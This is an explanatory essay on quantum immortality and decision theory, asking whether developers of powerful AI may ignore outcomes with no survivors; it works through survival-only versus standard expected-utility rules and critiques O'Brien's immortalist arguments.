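# Whether decisions about building powerful AI may ignore outcomes that leave no one alive

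## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The usual method is to give every possible outcome a value, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and add up the products. The sum includes outcomes in which everybody dies. Some people argue that these outcomes should not count because nobody will experience them. Builders of powerful AI who accepted this argument could ignore the chance that their systems kill everyone and consider only the futures in which someone is alive. The argument appears mainly in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and on internet forums, and no AI developer seems to have adopted it as policy.

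A reader of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, made the proposal in a short comment on *Transcript*, a post reproducing a question-and-answer session between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the hosts of the podcast Bankless. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, expects AI far more capable than people to kill everyone unless researchers learn how to make it care about human beings. In the session, he compares AI to a bomb that anyone could make from laundry detergent. The bomb produces gold at every size until somebody builds one large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate exactly what size that is.

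The commenter took Yudkowsky to be a proponent of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The commenter reasoned that if AI has any chance of turning out well, there will be "some branches where all is going to be well", even if AI sterilises most branches. The commenter dismissed the sterilised branches ("Who cares for those!") and said the survivors will look around and find everything fine. The commenter meant to accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency, and added that he might still be right about AI. Another reader answered that the same reasoning would excuse people from caring about their own deaths.

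The comment combines a claim about physics, that branches with survivors exist, with a rule that a person choosing now should judge the options only by what happens in those branches. Someone could believe the claim and still care about the branches where everyone dies. The rule also doesn't depend on the claim, since someone who thinks there is only one world could still choose to ignore possible outcomes that leave no survivors.

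### What "ignoring" extinction can mean

An annihilation-type outcome is one that leaves no observer alive to experience it or look back on it. This excludes a disaster that kills nearly everyone, because the survivors would remember it, and a future in which an AI keeps people alive in misery. The clearest example is vacuum decay, which O'Brien (2025) describes in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. The space around us may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a random quantum fluctuation tipped a small region into a lower one, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, giving no warning, and almost certainly kill everything in its path.

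People who say that an outcome with no survivors does not count may mean different things. They may want to leave it out of the average and judge an option by what happens if someone survives. Or they may want to include it with a value of zero, on the ground that a world without people contains nothing good or bad. A teacher faces the same choice with a missed exam. Excusing the exam leaves the pupil's average unchanged, while entering a zero lowers it. Likewise, a zero can greatly lower an option's average when the alternative was worth something, so "nothing of value is there" does not imply "it makes no difference", though the two are easily confused.

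Others count extinction only as the deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive and leave out everyone who would have been born later. This is a position about whose lives matter, so anyone who holds it has to apply it to good outcomes too, and cannot count the existence of those later people as a benefit of a flourishing future.

The forum commenter gets the intended result only by leaving extinction out of the average. If the average includes outcomes in which no one survives, they still count against the project, whether they are valued at zero or as eight billion deaths.

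### The two rules, with an example

Write *p* for the probability of an outcome and *v* for its value. The standard rule, which economists and philosophers know as expected utility, ranks options by the probability-weighted sum over all outcomes, annihilation included:

standard value = sum of *p* × *v* over all outcomes

The survival-only rule ranks options by their average value across the outcomes in which someone survives:

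survival-only value = (sum of *p* × *v* over outcomes with survivors) ÷ (probability that someone survives)

The division makes the result a conditional expectation, the value to expect given that someone survives. Without the division, leaving out the annihilation term would have the same effect as assigning annihilation a value of zero.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a society can either build a powerful AI now or wait. Waiting is worth 60 for certain. Building can end in three ways:

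| Result of building | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Fair world | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Annihilation | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 45. A society that follows the standard rule waits, because 45 is less than 60. A society that follows the survival-only rule divides 45 by 0.5, the probability of survival, and builds, because the result, 90, is more than 60. Both societies agree on the facts, including the 50% chance that building kills everyone.

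They would probably still disagree if the standard society changed the value it gives to extinction. That value would have to reach 30 for building to score as high as waiting (45 + 0.5 × 30 = 60), which means valuing an empty planet more than half as much as the fair world. A society that thought extinction much worse than nothing and valued it at −100 would score building at −5.

The two rules differ more as annihilation becomes more likely. If the flourishing world remains four times as likely as the fair one and *q* is the chance of annihilation, the standard value of building is 90 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 60 only if *q* is below one third. The survival-only value is 90 for any *q* below 100%, so at a 99% chance of annihilation, building still scores 90 under that rule but 0.9 under the standard one. At 100%, the survival-only value is undefined because calculating it requires dividing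 by zero.

The two rules would rank the options in the same order for most decisions. This happens whenever every option carries the same chance of annihilation, short of certainty, because the annihilation term then adds the same amount to each. Someone who follows the survival-only rule could therefore hold ordinary views about taxes and hospitals. The rules can rank options differently only when the choice changes the odds of extinction, as building a powerful AI does in the example.

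### The value hidden in the survival-only rule

Dropping annihilation sounds like declining to put a value on it. A little algebra shows otherwise. Let *s* be an option's average value across the outcomes in which someone survives, *q* its probability of annihilation, and *x* whatever value a person gives to annihilation. The standard value of the option is (1 − *q*)*s* + *qx*. To find the *x* that makes this equal to the survival-only value, set the two equal:

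(1 − *q*)*s* + *qx* = *s*

*qx* = *qs*

*x* = *s*, as long as *q* is not zero

So dropping annihilation gives an option the same score as keeping it and valuing it at the survivors' average for that option. In the example, 40 + 5 + (0.5 × 90) = 90, which is also the score when annihilation is dropped.

A value of 90 ranks extinction close to the flourishing world and well above the fair world, where people are still alive. The value also depends on which option society chooses. Suppose that waiting carried a 1% chance of annihilation from some other cause, such as an asteroid, and was worth 60 if the asteroid missed. The survival-only value of waiting would still be 60, so by the same algebra extinction would count for 60 if society waits, although the same outcome counts for 90 if society builds.

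This cannot happen under the standard rule, because an outcome has the same value whichever option leads to it. A defender of the survival-only rule might reply that the algebra only redescribes the rule, and that someone can leave extinction out without believing that an empty planet has a value of 90. That is a fair point about psychology, but the choices are the same either way. One of the main points in dispute is whether a person can choose consistently when the value they in effect give extinction changes with the option.

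### Many worlds

Nothing so far needs quantum mechanics. The physics comes in because many worlds seems to guarantee that somebody survives.

Physicists describe an unmeasured particle by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that combines all the results a measurement might give. A measurement shows only one of them, and in the textbook account the wavefunction "collapses" at random to that result. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that there is no collapse, that every result occurs, and that observers see only one because they have split along with everything else. The physicist Lev Vaidman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), defines a world as the totality of large objects, from stars and cities to people and grains of sand, in a definite state. Each world has one past and many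 futures. A person alive today remembers a single life but will have many successors in 2030, and Vaidman holds that it makes no sense to ask which of them that person will be.

The many-worlds interpretation is a minority view among physicists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey of quantum mechanics researchers by the journal *Nature*, in which 15% of respondents favoured many worlds and 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that many students learn. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct; the others considered theirs adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances. *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 people and got a little over 1,100 answers, so the results may over-represent those who care about the question.

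### Branch weight

Under many worlds, every possible result of a measurement happens, so it is not obvious what a probability could be. Quantum theory gives each branch a number called an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch's weight. The weights of all the branches add up to one. If ordinary quantum theory gives result A a chance of one third and result B a chance of two thirds, then under many worlds both results are certain to occur, and their branches have weights of one third and two thirds.

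Vaidman calls this quantity the measure of existence. He notes that nobody can feel it, since the world looks equally bright to a person in a low-weight branch and a person in a high-weight one. Correct predictions still require it, because treating the branches as equally likely would give A and B even odds, which contradicts experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore adds a postulate that an observer should set the probability of a result in proportion to the total weight of the worlds that contain it.

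There is a long-running dispute over whether many worlds can justify that step. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to derive it from principles of rational choice, and most recent papers on their attempt are critical. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, go further and argue that, for structural reasons, no approach to the problem can succeed. If they are right, the forum argument has no basis in physics.

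The phrase "some branches" doesn't specify how much weight those branches have, which matters to the argument. A good branch exists whether its weight is one half or one in a trillion. In the build-or-wait example, the percentages can stand for weights: 0.4 for the flourishing branches, 0.1 for the fair ones and 0.5 for those in which everyone is dead. Someone following the survival-only rule discards the 0.5 and scales the other two up to 0.8 and 0.2, while someone following the standard rule leaves all three unchanged.

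### Observation selection

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A surgeon who asks former patients how their operations went will not hear from anyone who died during surgery. *Are There Many Worlds?* (2014) applies the idea to places. Nobody should be surprised to live somewhere habitable, because observers can only find themselves in places where they can exist.

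Some philosophers explain the laws of nature in the same way. Small changes to the physical constants would apparently rule out life. As O'Brien describes the explanation, if there are a great many universes with different constants, a few will suit life by chance, and observers can find themselves only in those.

There is disagreement about how much such reasoning proves. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that only histories with life contain anyone to ask the question, but says this alone does not stop the existence of life from being evidence. *How to Select Observers* (2020) traces many of the disagreements to an unstated assumption about whether an observer is picked from a set of worlds, which generally produces selection effects, or is simply in a set of worlds, which generally does not.

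Even an undisputed selection effect concerns what survivors will see, and getting from that to what a society should choose takes a further argument. Historians who look back on the decision to build will have survived it, so they are right to leave out the worlds where everyone died when they average over the worlds they might be in. This is the survival-only calculation, and it gives them an average of 90. The society that has yet to decide does not have their evidence of survival. It also cannot learn much from their average, which would be 90 whether building killed everyone in half the branches, by weight, or in 99% of them.

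### Where the views part

Philosophers have mostly looked for that argument in the survival gamble, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether a person lives. It tests ideas about probability and identity, and gives nobody a reason to take such a risk. Immortalists hold that, if many worlds is true, a rational person should expect to find themselves alive afterwards. O'Brien counts the physicist Max Tegmark among them. Mortalists, including Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, hold that the gamble is as dangerous under many worlds as in a single world.

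Even if the immortalists are right that nobody should expect to experience annihilation, the proposal also depends on the disputed claim that experience is all a person has reason to care about. A parent who wants her children to live seems to want something that she could lose without ever knowing it. Another question is whether people can act on the weight the proposal gives to extinction, which changes, without working against their own aims.

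In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin imagine someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but is sure of surviving in some branch. They ask whether that person would more probably have survived because the danger was never real or because humanity was extremely lucky.

The last disagreement is about AI itself. The forum argument assumes that AI kills everyone in some branches from the present but not in others, and that where it does, nobody is left to experience the result. Both assumptions could be wrong. Nearly all of these branches might already lead to the same outcome, and a catastrophe might leave a few people alive or unfold slowly enough for its victims to know what was happening.

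## The case for dropping branches in which no one survives

Hugh Everett left no written account of the survival gamble, though he may have thought a person should expect to survive it. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, cites a biographical sketch by Eugene Shikhovtsev as evidence that Everett privately believed in his own survival, possibly as early as 1957. Another biographer, Peter Byrne, thinks this unlikely, because the idea guarantees only that most of a person's copies will die.

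The argument appeared in 1986 in *The Mystery of the Quantum World*, a book by the physicist Euan Squires. Mallah thinks this may have been its first published mention. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives the reasoning from the book's second edition. Suppose a quantum event either kills a person instantly or leaves them unharmed. Afterwards, the person is alive in one branch and dead in another. If there is no life after death, nobody can observe their own instant death, so the person could observe only survival. Squires concluded that the person should always expect to survive.

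Max Tegmark made the idea widely known. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997), he looked for an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from its main rivals, which all use the same rule to calculate what a person will perceive. He argued that the rule doesn't apply when the person's life depends on the result, because probabilities mean nothing to a dead observer. In a single world, someone who faces ten events, each with an even chance of killing them, has about one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. Under many worlds, Tegmark wrote, exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after each event, so the person should expect to survive with "100% certainty". He added that other people see the person die in almost all the resulting branches. After ten events, those branches have about 99.9% of the weight.

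Sources differ on whether Tegmark is an immortalist. O'Brien classes him as one because he expects to survive the gamble. According to Mallah, Tegmark accepts the gamble but rejects quantum immortality, the broader claim that a person should expect to survive every danger. In a comment that Mallah quotes, Tegmark says that if the broader argument worked, he should expect to become the oldest person on the planet. He thinks it fails because most people die gradually, becoming less and less self-aware. The two descriptions are compatible, since someone can expect to survive a sudden quantum event and still expect to die gradually of old age. Tegmark may also have become less sure that he would survive the gamble. Wilson (2020), in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, notes that Tegmark's 2014 book questions the role of infinity in the argument.

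### From expecting to survive to choosing

Squires and Tegmark were mainly concerned with what a person would observe. In a 2000 paper, "What is it like to be Schrödinger's cat?", the philosopher Peter Lewis worked out what this would mean for choices. He was writing about the "many minds" interpretation, a close relative of many worlds that describes branching in terms of observers' minds, but he thought his argument applied to many worlds as well. Papineau's "Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat" sets out the argument in order to reject it.

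In one thought experiment, a person can either accept a gamble with even odds of survival or refuse it and face a significant chance of an unpleasant but nonfatal punishment. To keep the example simple, the person doesn't care about the grief of friends and relatives. Most people would refuse the gamble. Peter Lewis argued that the many-minds view implies the person should accept it, because their only successor is unharmed. In his account, only outcomes in which the person has a successor count, and their probabilities "need to be renormalized until they sum to one".

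Renormalising is the same as dividing by the probability of survival, as the survival-only rule does. Suppose that coming through unharmed is worth 100, the punishment is worth 40 and death is worth 0, and that refusing carries a 30% chance of punishment. Refusing is worth 82 under either rule (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40). The gamble, with its 50% chance of survival, is worth 50 under the standard rule, so the person refuses. Under the survival-only rule it is worth 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100, so the person accepts. Peter Lewis considered this implication absurd and used it against the theory.

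David Lewis, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in a June 2001 lecture in Canberra, published in 2004. He argued that nobody should expect the experience of being dead to any degree, "because there is no such experience" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, a 2007 blog post about the lecture). Papineau reports that Lewis applied the rule linking expectations to branch weights only to experiences, not to events that happen whether or not anyone experiences them. It would follow that people need not consider the risk of death when they make decisions.

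David Lewis found this conclusion frightening, partly because survivors might be in a terrible condition. He thought it gave people a reason to wish the theory false, which is different from a reason to believe it false. Peter Lewis found the conclusion absurd, while the forum commenter took comfort from it. Neither philosopher accepted the theory.

### The argument step by step

The immortalist argument can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

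1. Every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch.
2. Nobody experiences their own absence, so a person whom the event kills instantly experiences nothing in that branch.
3. What matters to a person making a choice is what their successors will experience.
4. Therefore, only branches in which the person has a surviving successor enter into the choice.

The second premise is hard to deny, but it proves little by itself. If there were only one world, people who died still wouldn't experience being dead, and this would give them no reason to expect to survive. *Expecting Immortality* suggests a person may have "negative expectations", meaning they don't expect any further experiences.

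The first premise is supposed to make the difference. Under many worlds, when a person dies in one branch, someone who remembers being that person survives in another. The blog post compares this to a person who splits in two like an amoeba, after which one half dies before waking up. The person has nothing to anticipate in that half's future but still has something to anticipate in the other's. For an immortalist, the person's experience has continued in one successor instead of two, so it has not ended.

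This reasoning assumes that a person lives on in a successor in whatever sense matters. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018), which is sympathetic to the idea, makes this assumption explicit. It bases immortality on a very large universe and a "copy-friendly" view of personal identity, on which living on as a copy can count as surviving. Because the universe could be very large for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics, someone who rejects many worlds could make much the same argument about exact copies of themselves on distant planets.

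The third premise is a claim about what people have reason to value, and it does not follow from physics. Without it, the first two premises give no reason to drop any branches.

Papineau considers another argument for the conclusion, one that does not rely on the third premise. Some versions of many minds hold that the future divides into definite branches only because minds experience it that way. If so, a future without minds contains no branches, and someone who leaves it out of a calculation omits nothing real. This would support ignoring extinction better than it supports ignoring a single death, because when one person dies, other people's minds can still make that future a definite branch. Papineau remarks that it would not be very reassuring if the theory implied that people should refuse the survival gamble but that actions likely to destroy all sentient life were not dangerous.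 Most versions of many worlds avoid this implication, because they explain branches by physical processes that need no observer.

### The conditions

The argument covers only some ways of dying. Mallah reports that Tegmark placed two conditions on the survival gamble. The event must be genuinely quantum, and death must come before the person in the doomed branch can become aware of it.

The quantum condition ensures that there is a branch in which the person lives. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't ensure this. A player who doesn't know the top card of a shuffled deck may give each of the 52 cards an equal chance, but the deck is already in one order, and that order will be the same in practically all the branches that develop from the present. If the player's life depended on the top card being an ace, and it was a seven, there might be practically no branches in which the player survived.

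The condition about awareness ensures that the doomed branch contains no successor whose experience would count. If death came an hour after the quantum event, that branch would contain a successor who lived through the hour and might learn what was about to happen. That successor's experience would matter under the immortalist's third premise. Wilson adds that death must be certain as well as swift, because an event that only injures the person leaves a successor who has to live with the injury.

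Wilson also describes how an observer's expectations depend on whether her own life is at risk. Someone who watches a series of quantum events from a safe position should expect to see a mixture of results in the usual proportions, because she is present in every branch. If her life depends on the same events, with the same branch weights, immortalists say that she should expect to see only results that she survives, however small the combined weight of those branches. They reach this answer by calculating her expectations only over branches in which she is present.

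All of this concerns an idealised thought experiment, and gives nobody a reason to risk their life.

### What will happen, and where I will find myself

The most developed recent defence of immortalism is Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which *Synthese* accepted in 2025. O'Brien focuses on sudden events such as vacuum decay. He argues that much of the dispute arises because the question "What should I expect?" is ambiguous. It can mean "What should I expect to happen?" (his "objective" question) or "In which future should I expect to find myself?" (his "subjective" question).

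O'Brien agrees with mortalists that branch weights answer the objective question, even when it concerns a person's own death. If the branches in which she dies have half the weight, she should give her death a probability of one half. He takes the subjective question to be what her successor should expect to experience, assuming she will have one, so branches without a successor are irrelevant to it. He stresses that he discards these branches, like an excused exam, rather than giving them a value of zero.

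O'Brien compares the subjective question to asking what sort of home someone could provide if they had a child. Where the person would live without a child doesn't affect the answer. The comparison shows that the subjective question makes sense, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to do. A woman deciding whether to have a child needs to compare her life with a child to her life without one, and the conditional question covers only the first. Likewise, what survivors would experience is only half of what a society needs to compare, unless it has a reason to care only about the subjective question.

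O'Brien thinks that no objective fact settles which question a person ought to care about, so he does not claim that mortalists are mistaken. He also limits what an immortalist may leave out, because people care about many things besides their own experiences, especially what happens to those they love, and he does not want to call this irrational. He proposes that rational agents should consider only their living successors when they assess the value that comes from personal experience, but should count other kinds of value in every branch.

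This restriction matters a great deal for the AI case. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 60, while building was worth 45 under the standard rule and 90 under the survival-only rule. Suppose that a share *e* of what someone values in each outcome is their own experience, and that the rest is everything else they care about. They apply the survival-only rule to the first part and the standard rule to the rest, so for them the value of building is:

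90*e* + 45(1 − *e*) = 45 + 45*e*

This is more than 60 only if *e* is above one third. If the chance of annihilation rises from 50% to 99%, the standard value of building falls to 0.9, and *e* has to be above about two thirds. A person whose own experience makes up less than a third of what they value would therefore refuse to build in both cases, while someone for whom it makes up more than two thirds would build at any risk short of certainty.

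Few people deciding whether to build a powerful AI would admit to giving their own experience that much importance, and it would be a poor basis for a decision made for everyone else. Read strictly, O'Brien's premise lets a developer leave out the loss of her own future experience, but not anyone else's. If the other eight billion people each applied the premise to themselves and a government added up the results, the argument would work only for citizens who were immortalists and cared mostly about themselves. The rest could complain that the government had risked their lives because of a view they reject.

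Mallah raises a related worry about individuals. People who believe that the dead branches don't count might think it acceptable to kill someone, believing the victim will "end up in" a better place. Someone who follows O'Brien's restricted premise and cares about the victim could not reason this way, because the premise concerns only the chooser's own experience.

### A world that is constantly destroyed

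O'Brien's main positive argument is a science-fiction story about a whole civilisation. Twenty years from now, engineers discover a cheap and clean way to produce fusion energy, and within another twenty years it supplies almost all the world's power. Sixty years from now, physicists complete a fundamental theory that has passed every test. The theory implies that the fusion reactors should be causing vacuum decay at an alarming rate, and that everyone should expect to die within the next five minutes. Yet the reactors have been running for more than twenty years, and everybody is fine.

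Some people conclude that the theory must contain a mistake. When nobody can find one, scientists come to accept that many worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying the world all along, except in the branches where people survive to discuss it. If "within five minutes" means an average wait of five minutes, the weight of those branches is roughly *e*<sup>−2,100,000</sup> (*e* is about 2.718), because twenty years contain about 2.1 million five-minute periods. Written as a decimal, that number has more than 900,000 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

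At first, the mortalists in the story are terrified. They agree the reactors must stop, but not on how to stop them. Turning them off immediately would cause economic collapse, famine and war, but phasing them out would mean accepting almost certain destruction in the meantime. Most of the public doesn't believe the physicists. The years pass and life remains pleasant. Some mortalists become immortalists, and others still believe they are about to die but stop worrying. Children grow up with the immortalist view, and eventually people regard anyone still concerned as a fanatic. O'Brien says immortalism wins in the story "not by having a better argument", but for economic, social and psychological reasons.

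O'Brien's story is the closest published parallel to a civilisation that risks annihilation for a useful technology. O'Brien designed it to remove features of the survival gamble that might distort people's reactions. The reactors benefit everyone who survives, while the gamble only tests a theory, and vacuum decay leaves no relatives to grieve. The danger in the story is also continuous, so people cannot decide afresh each time whether to take part, and survival is so unlikely that nobody is tempted to attribute it to luck.

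He takes the story to show that people could live more easily with immortalism than with mortalism. If there is no objective fact about which attitude is rational, he argues, it is reasonable to prefer the one that people would settle on after long experience. He describes their acceptance as a form of "revealed preference", an economist's term for preferences inferred from people's choices. He also appeals to diachronic consistency, the principle that a rational person's preferences should not change arbitrarily over time. A mortalist who would give up mortalism after living with the reactors appears to violate this principle.

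### Whether the survivors' comfort is a reason

O'Brien anticipates the objection that the people in his story have normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as they always have. He accepts that their attitudes may form this way but denies that this makes the attitudes mistaken. However, the same process would produce the same comfort in cases where immortalism offers none. Suppose there is only one world, and a village in it lies below a volcano that geologists have good evidence is overdue to erupt. After twenty quiet years, most villagers will probably have stopped worrying. Nobody would conclude that dying in an eruption doesn't matter to them, or that they should turn down a free chance to move somewhere equally pleasant.

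If people become calm whether or not many worlds is true, their calm cannot be evidence for a view that depends on many worlds. O'Brien could answer that the villagers might explain their survival by luck, but the odds in his story are far too long for that. Those odds would affect what the survivors believe about physics, but would not show that they had stopped caring about the branches in which everyone dies.

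The appeal to revealed preference is also weak because choices reveal what people want only if they understand the options and can choose freely between them. Most people in the story don't believe in the danger, and those who do can stop it only by causing a famine or organising an enormous collective effort. Some characters keep the reactors running even though they would like to be rid of them. O'Brien makes the technology so useful and so hard to abandon that his characters have reasons to keep it that are unrelated to immortalism.

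A small change to the story would separate these motives. Suppose engineers offered the same people a harmless source of energy that worked just as well, could replace the reactors without disruption and cost one per cent more. The survivors would be slightly poorer, so anyone who cared only about what survivors experience would keep the old reactors. I suspect most people who believed the physicists would pay the extra one per cent, which would show that they prefer a world that isn't constantly destroyed.

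O'Brien himself points out a difficulty with the appeal to consistency over time. Almost all of a mortalist's successors in the story are dead and have no preferences, so it is unclear whose later preferences the earlier ones should match. He finds the principle indeterminate here, but still thinks that agreement with the survivors might make one attitude more fitting than the other. That settles the question by the preferences of a group selected by the event in dispute. A mortalist can reply that she knew in advance that any survivors would probably be comfortable, and that she objected to the gamble because there would be so few of them.

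The story is therefore better evidence about psychology than about rational choice. Even its psychological claim is a prediction about imaginary people, and O'Brien acknowledges that it can be doubted. If he is right that no objective fact decides the matter, such predictions may be among the few things left to argue about, but they would need to be about people who understood the danger and had a real alternative.

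His characters also never decide to take on the risk, because they believe the reactors are safe when they build them and learn of the danger only after depending on them for decades. A society deciding whether to build a powerful AI can consider the danger beforehand, while it can still wait and before people have had twenty years to get used to surviving.

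## The case for counting every branch by its weight

While a society is still deciding whether to build powerful AI, the branches in which everyone dies are part of the future it is choosing. Mortalists say it should count those branches in proportion to their weight, just as people in a single world would count a risk in proportion to its probability. They disagree about why, and some of their reasons are much better than others.

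### What the survival gamble destroys

Mallah asks how much conscious experience exists before and after the gamble, an amount he calls the measure of consciousness. If all minds were equally conscious, it would be the number of minds. He argues that under many worlds, a person's measure in a branch is proportional to the branch's weight, and that the measures of different people add up. Where time matters, he also multiplies by how long the minds are conscious.

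A harmless quantum measurement divides a person's measure among their successors and leaves the total unchanged, however many branches it produces. A survival gamble with even odds leaves a successor in only one of the two branches, so half the measure disappears. Mallah contrasts measure with what he calls effective probability, the share of the total measure that sees a particular result:

effective probability of a result = measure that sees the result ÷ total measure

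Suppose a person starts with a measure of 1, and results A and B have equal weight. In the gamble, the person dies if the result is B.

| | Measure that sees A | Measure that sees B | Total afterwards | Effective probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 ÷ 1 = 50% |
| Survival gamble | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 100% |

The successor who sees A is no better off after the gamble than after the harmless measurement. The probability of seeing A is higher only because A's measure is divided by a smaller total. After ten gambles, less than a thousandth of the original measure remains, but the effective probability of having survived is still 100%. Mallah thinks people overlook the loss because in most of life the total measure stays constant, so measure and probability rise and fall together.

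The survival-only rule makes the same division. Mallah's own formula for making decisions multiplies each person's measure in each branch by their quality of life there and adds the products without dividing. If the values in the build-or-wait example reflect how well people's lives go, his formula gives building the standard score of 45, not the survival-only score of 90.

An immortalist might deny that anything disappears. The philosopher Paul Tappenden argued against Papineau that a person whose life is at stake should no longer base expectations on branch weights. Mallah thinks this would make sense only if the survivors' consciousness grew to make up for the deaths. Nothing physical changes in a surviving branch when people in another branch die, so he sees no reason to believe that it grows. He adds that if a successor with half the weight had as much consciousness as the original person,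 every harmless measurement with two results would double the amount of human life, and measuring particles would do as much good as having children.

This deals with the claim that nothing is lost. But an immortalist can accept the loss and say that it doesn't matter, because they care about how good their successors' experience is, not how much of it there is. Mallah admits that no preference of this kind is correct or incorrect. He relies on having asked many believers in the gamble what they want, for example whether they would rather relive the same moments of their lives or die. He reports that all of them really did want more measure. He was trying to convert these people, so their answers are weak evidence about what anyone else wants. Mallah has explained where the 100% comes from and shown that it leaves out a loss, but he has not shown that everyone must mind the loss.

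### Slow deaths and distant planets

Mallah tries to close this gap by changing how long death takes. Suppose the doomed successor takes several minutes to die. During those minutes there are two successors, one unharmed and one dying, and the gamble was plainly a bad idea. Once the dying one is dead, the unharmed successor is in the same physical state as if the other had died instantly. No consciousness has moved over from the dead branch. Mallah concludes that an instant death leaves things no better than a slow one.

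Immortalists can answer that only a slow death leaves someone to suffer it, which is why Tegmark required death to come before awareness. That is a fair answer about suffering, but their view still has a problem when no one suffers. Suppose the doomed successor enjoys five pleasant minutes, suspecting nothing, and then dies instantly. If the rest of a full life is worth 100 and the five minutes are worth 0.01, an immortalist who averages over both successors values the gamble at about 50. If death had come five minutes earlier, only one successor would count and the gamble would be worth 100, so adding five pleasant minutes halves its value.

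The immortalist could avoid this result by averaging separately at each moment over the successors alive then. The pleasant minutes would then do no harm. But the only bad thing about a slow death would be the discomfort of dying, and the argument would extend to any illness that a person survives in some branch. O'Brien doesn't have to choose between these answers, because he restricts his defence in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* to deaths with no delay, but anyone applying the argument to real dangers would have to choose.

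Mallah's other example doesn't involve quantum mechanics. In a large enough universe, some distant planets would contain exact copies of the people on Earth. Suppose that all the copies of one person take an ordinary gamble, and small physical differences between the planets cause half of them to die. Nobody would tell any of these people that the gamble was safe because copies elsewhere would live. Yet the overall result is the same as in the quantum case, because half of the copies die.

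Mallah argues that physical continuity can't be what matters, since even a person's atoms change over the years. He thinks someone who vanished while an exact copy appeared elsewhere, as in the *Star Trek* transporter, would have nothing to fear. If he is right, we should judge the planets and the branches the same way, even though the people on the planets were physically separate all along.

An immortalist can agree that the two gambles are alike and conclude that both are harmless, since Turchin's version of immortality does not depend on quantum mechanics. This is consistent, but in a universe that large it would also make every road accident harmless to the victim. Alternatively, an immortalist can say that someone on a planet already has a definite future without knowing what it is, whereas a person about to branch has no definite future yet. That difference is real, but it is hard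 to see why it should matter to someone who thinks that psychological continuity is what makes survival worth having. The planets example makes it hard to believe that only quantum deaths are harmless, though it does not refute immortalism.

### A probability used too early

Peter Lewis scales the chance of survival up to 100%, which Papineau calls "premature renormalization". Papineau accepts that figure for the successor who emerges unharmed, because survival is certain relative to that successor's branch. But the person deciding whether to gamble is in an earlier branch, and relative to that branch, the branches in which they die still have half the weight. Papineau sees no reason to apply the survivor's figure to the earlier decision. Similarly, a driver who has arrived home can be certain that she arrived, but this gave her no reason to leave her seat belt off when she set out.

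Mallah would divide a branch's weight by the total weight remaining, but only after a split, when a person is in one of the branches and has not yet seen which. Someone choosing before the split has no such uncertainty, because on the many-worlds interpretation they may know exactly what will happen in every branch.

O'Brien replies that Papineau has assumed what he needed to prove. Under many worlds, everything that can happen does happen, so there are no objective probabilities, only weights, and the dispute is about how those weights should guide a person's expectations. Papineau could answer by supposing that two exactly similar people already exist before the split, each of whom will see one result but doesn't know which. David Lewis once proposed such an account of identity, but it requires a hidden fact that distinguishes the two people, and O'Brien points out that Carroll and others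 who favour a sparse version of many worlds don't believe in such facts.

Papineau has a better answer. In a single world, people also take it for granted that chances should guide their choices, and nobody has explained why. Papineau argues that a believer in many worlds can treat the rule about weights as equally basic, and is no worse off for lacking a proof. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, goes further and claims that many worlds makes better sense of probability than the orthodox view does. *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) argues that a person's confidence in surviving can match the objective chance even if many worlds is true, and attributes the apparent conflict to terms that have no clear meaning in quantum theory.

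Papineau is right about the arithmetic. O'Brien agrees that weights give a person's chance of dying, so by his standards too it is a mistake to enter 100% as the chance of survival in a calculation. Peter Lewis's argument therefore fails. O'Brien's position still stands because it is a claim about value and doesn't depend on the 100% figure.

### Caring about what nobody will experience

Papineau considers the simplest form of that claim, which is that only experiences have value, so a future without them has no value and can be ignored. He answers that it would be unusual but not confused for someone to want their secret garden to flourish after they die, even if they know that no conscious being will ever enjoy it.

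He also makes the more ordinary argument that if an outcome is valuable because it contains a person's future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less. Choices depend on differences in value, so the person has a reason to avoid death whatever number they assign to it. If the absence of experience did make an outcome irrelevant, people in a single world could also ignore the risk of death, and hardly anyone believes they can.

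O'Brien accepts the garden example, so he restricts the immortalist premise to a person's own experience. He answers the comparison with a single world by giving the usual immortalist reply, that experience continues in the surviving branch, and he calls death in the gamble only "a failure to fission".

That is a loss to a person who hoped both successors would have long and happy lives, because they get only half of what they hoped for. Papineau's argument gives such people a good reason to avoid the gamble. A person who wanted only to go on having experiences has lost nothing they wanted, but it seems unlikely that many people want only that.

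### One successor's good luck and another's death

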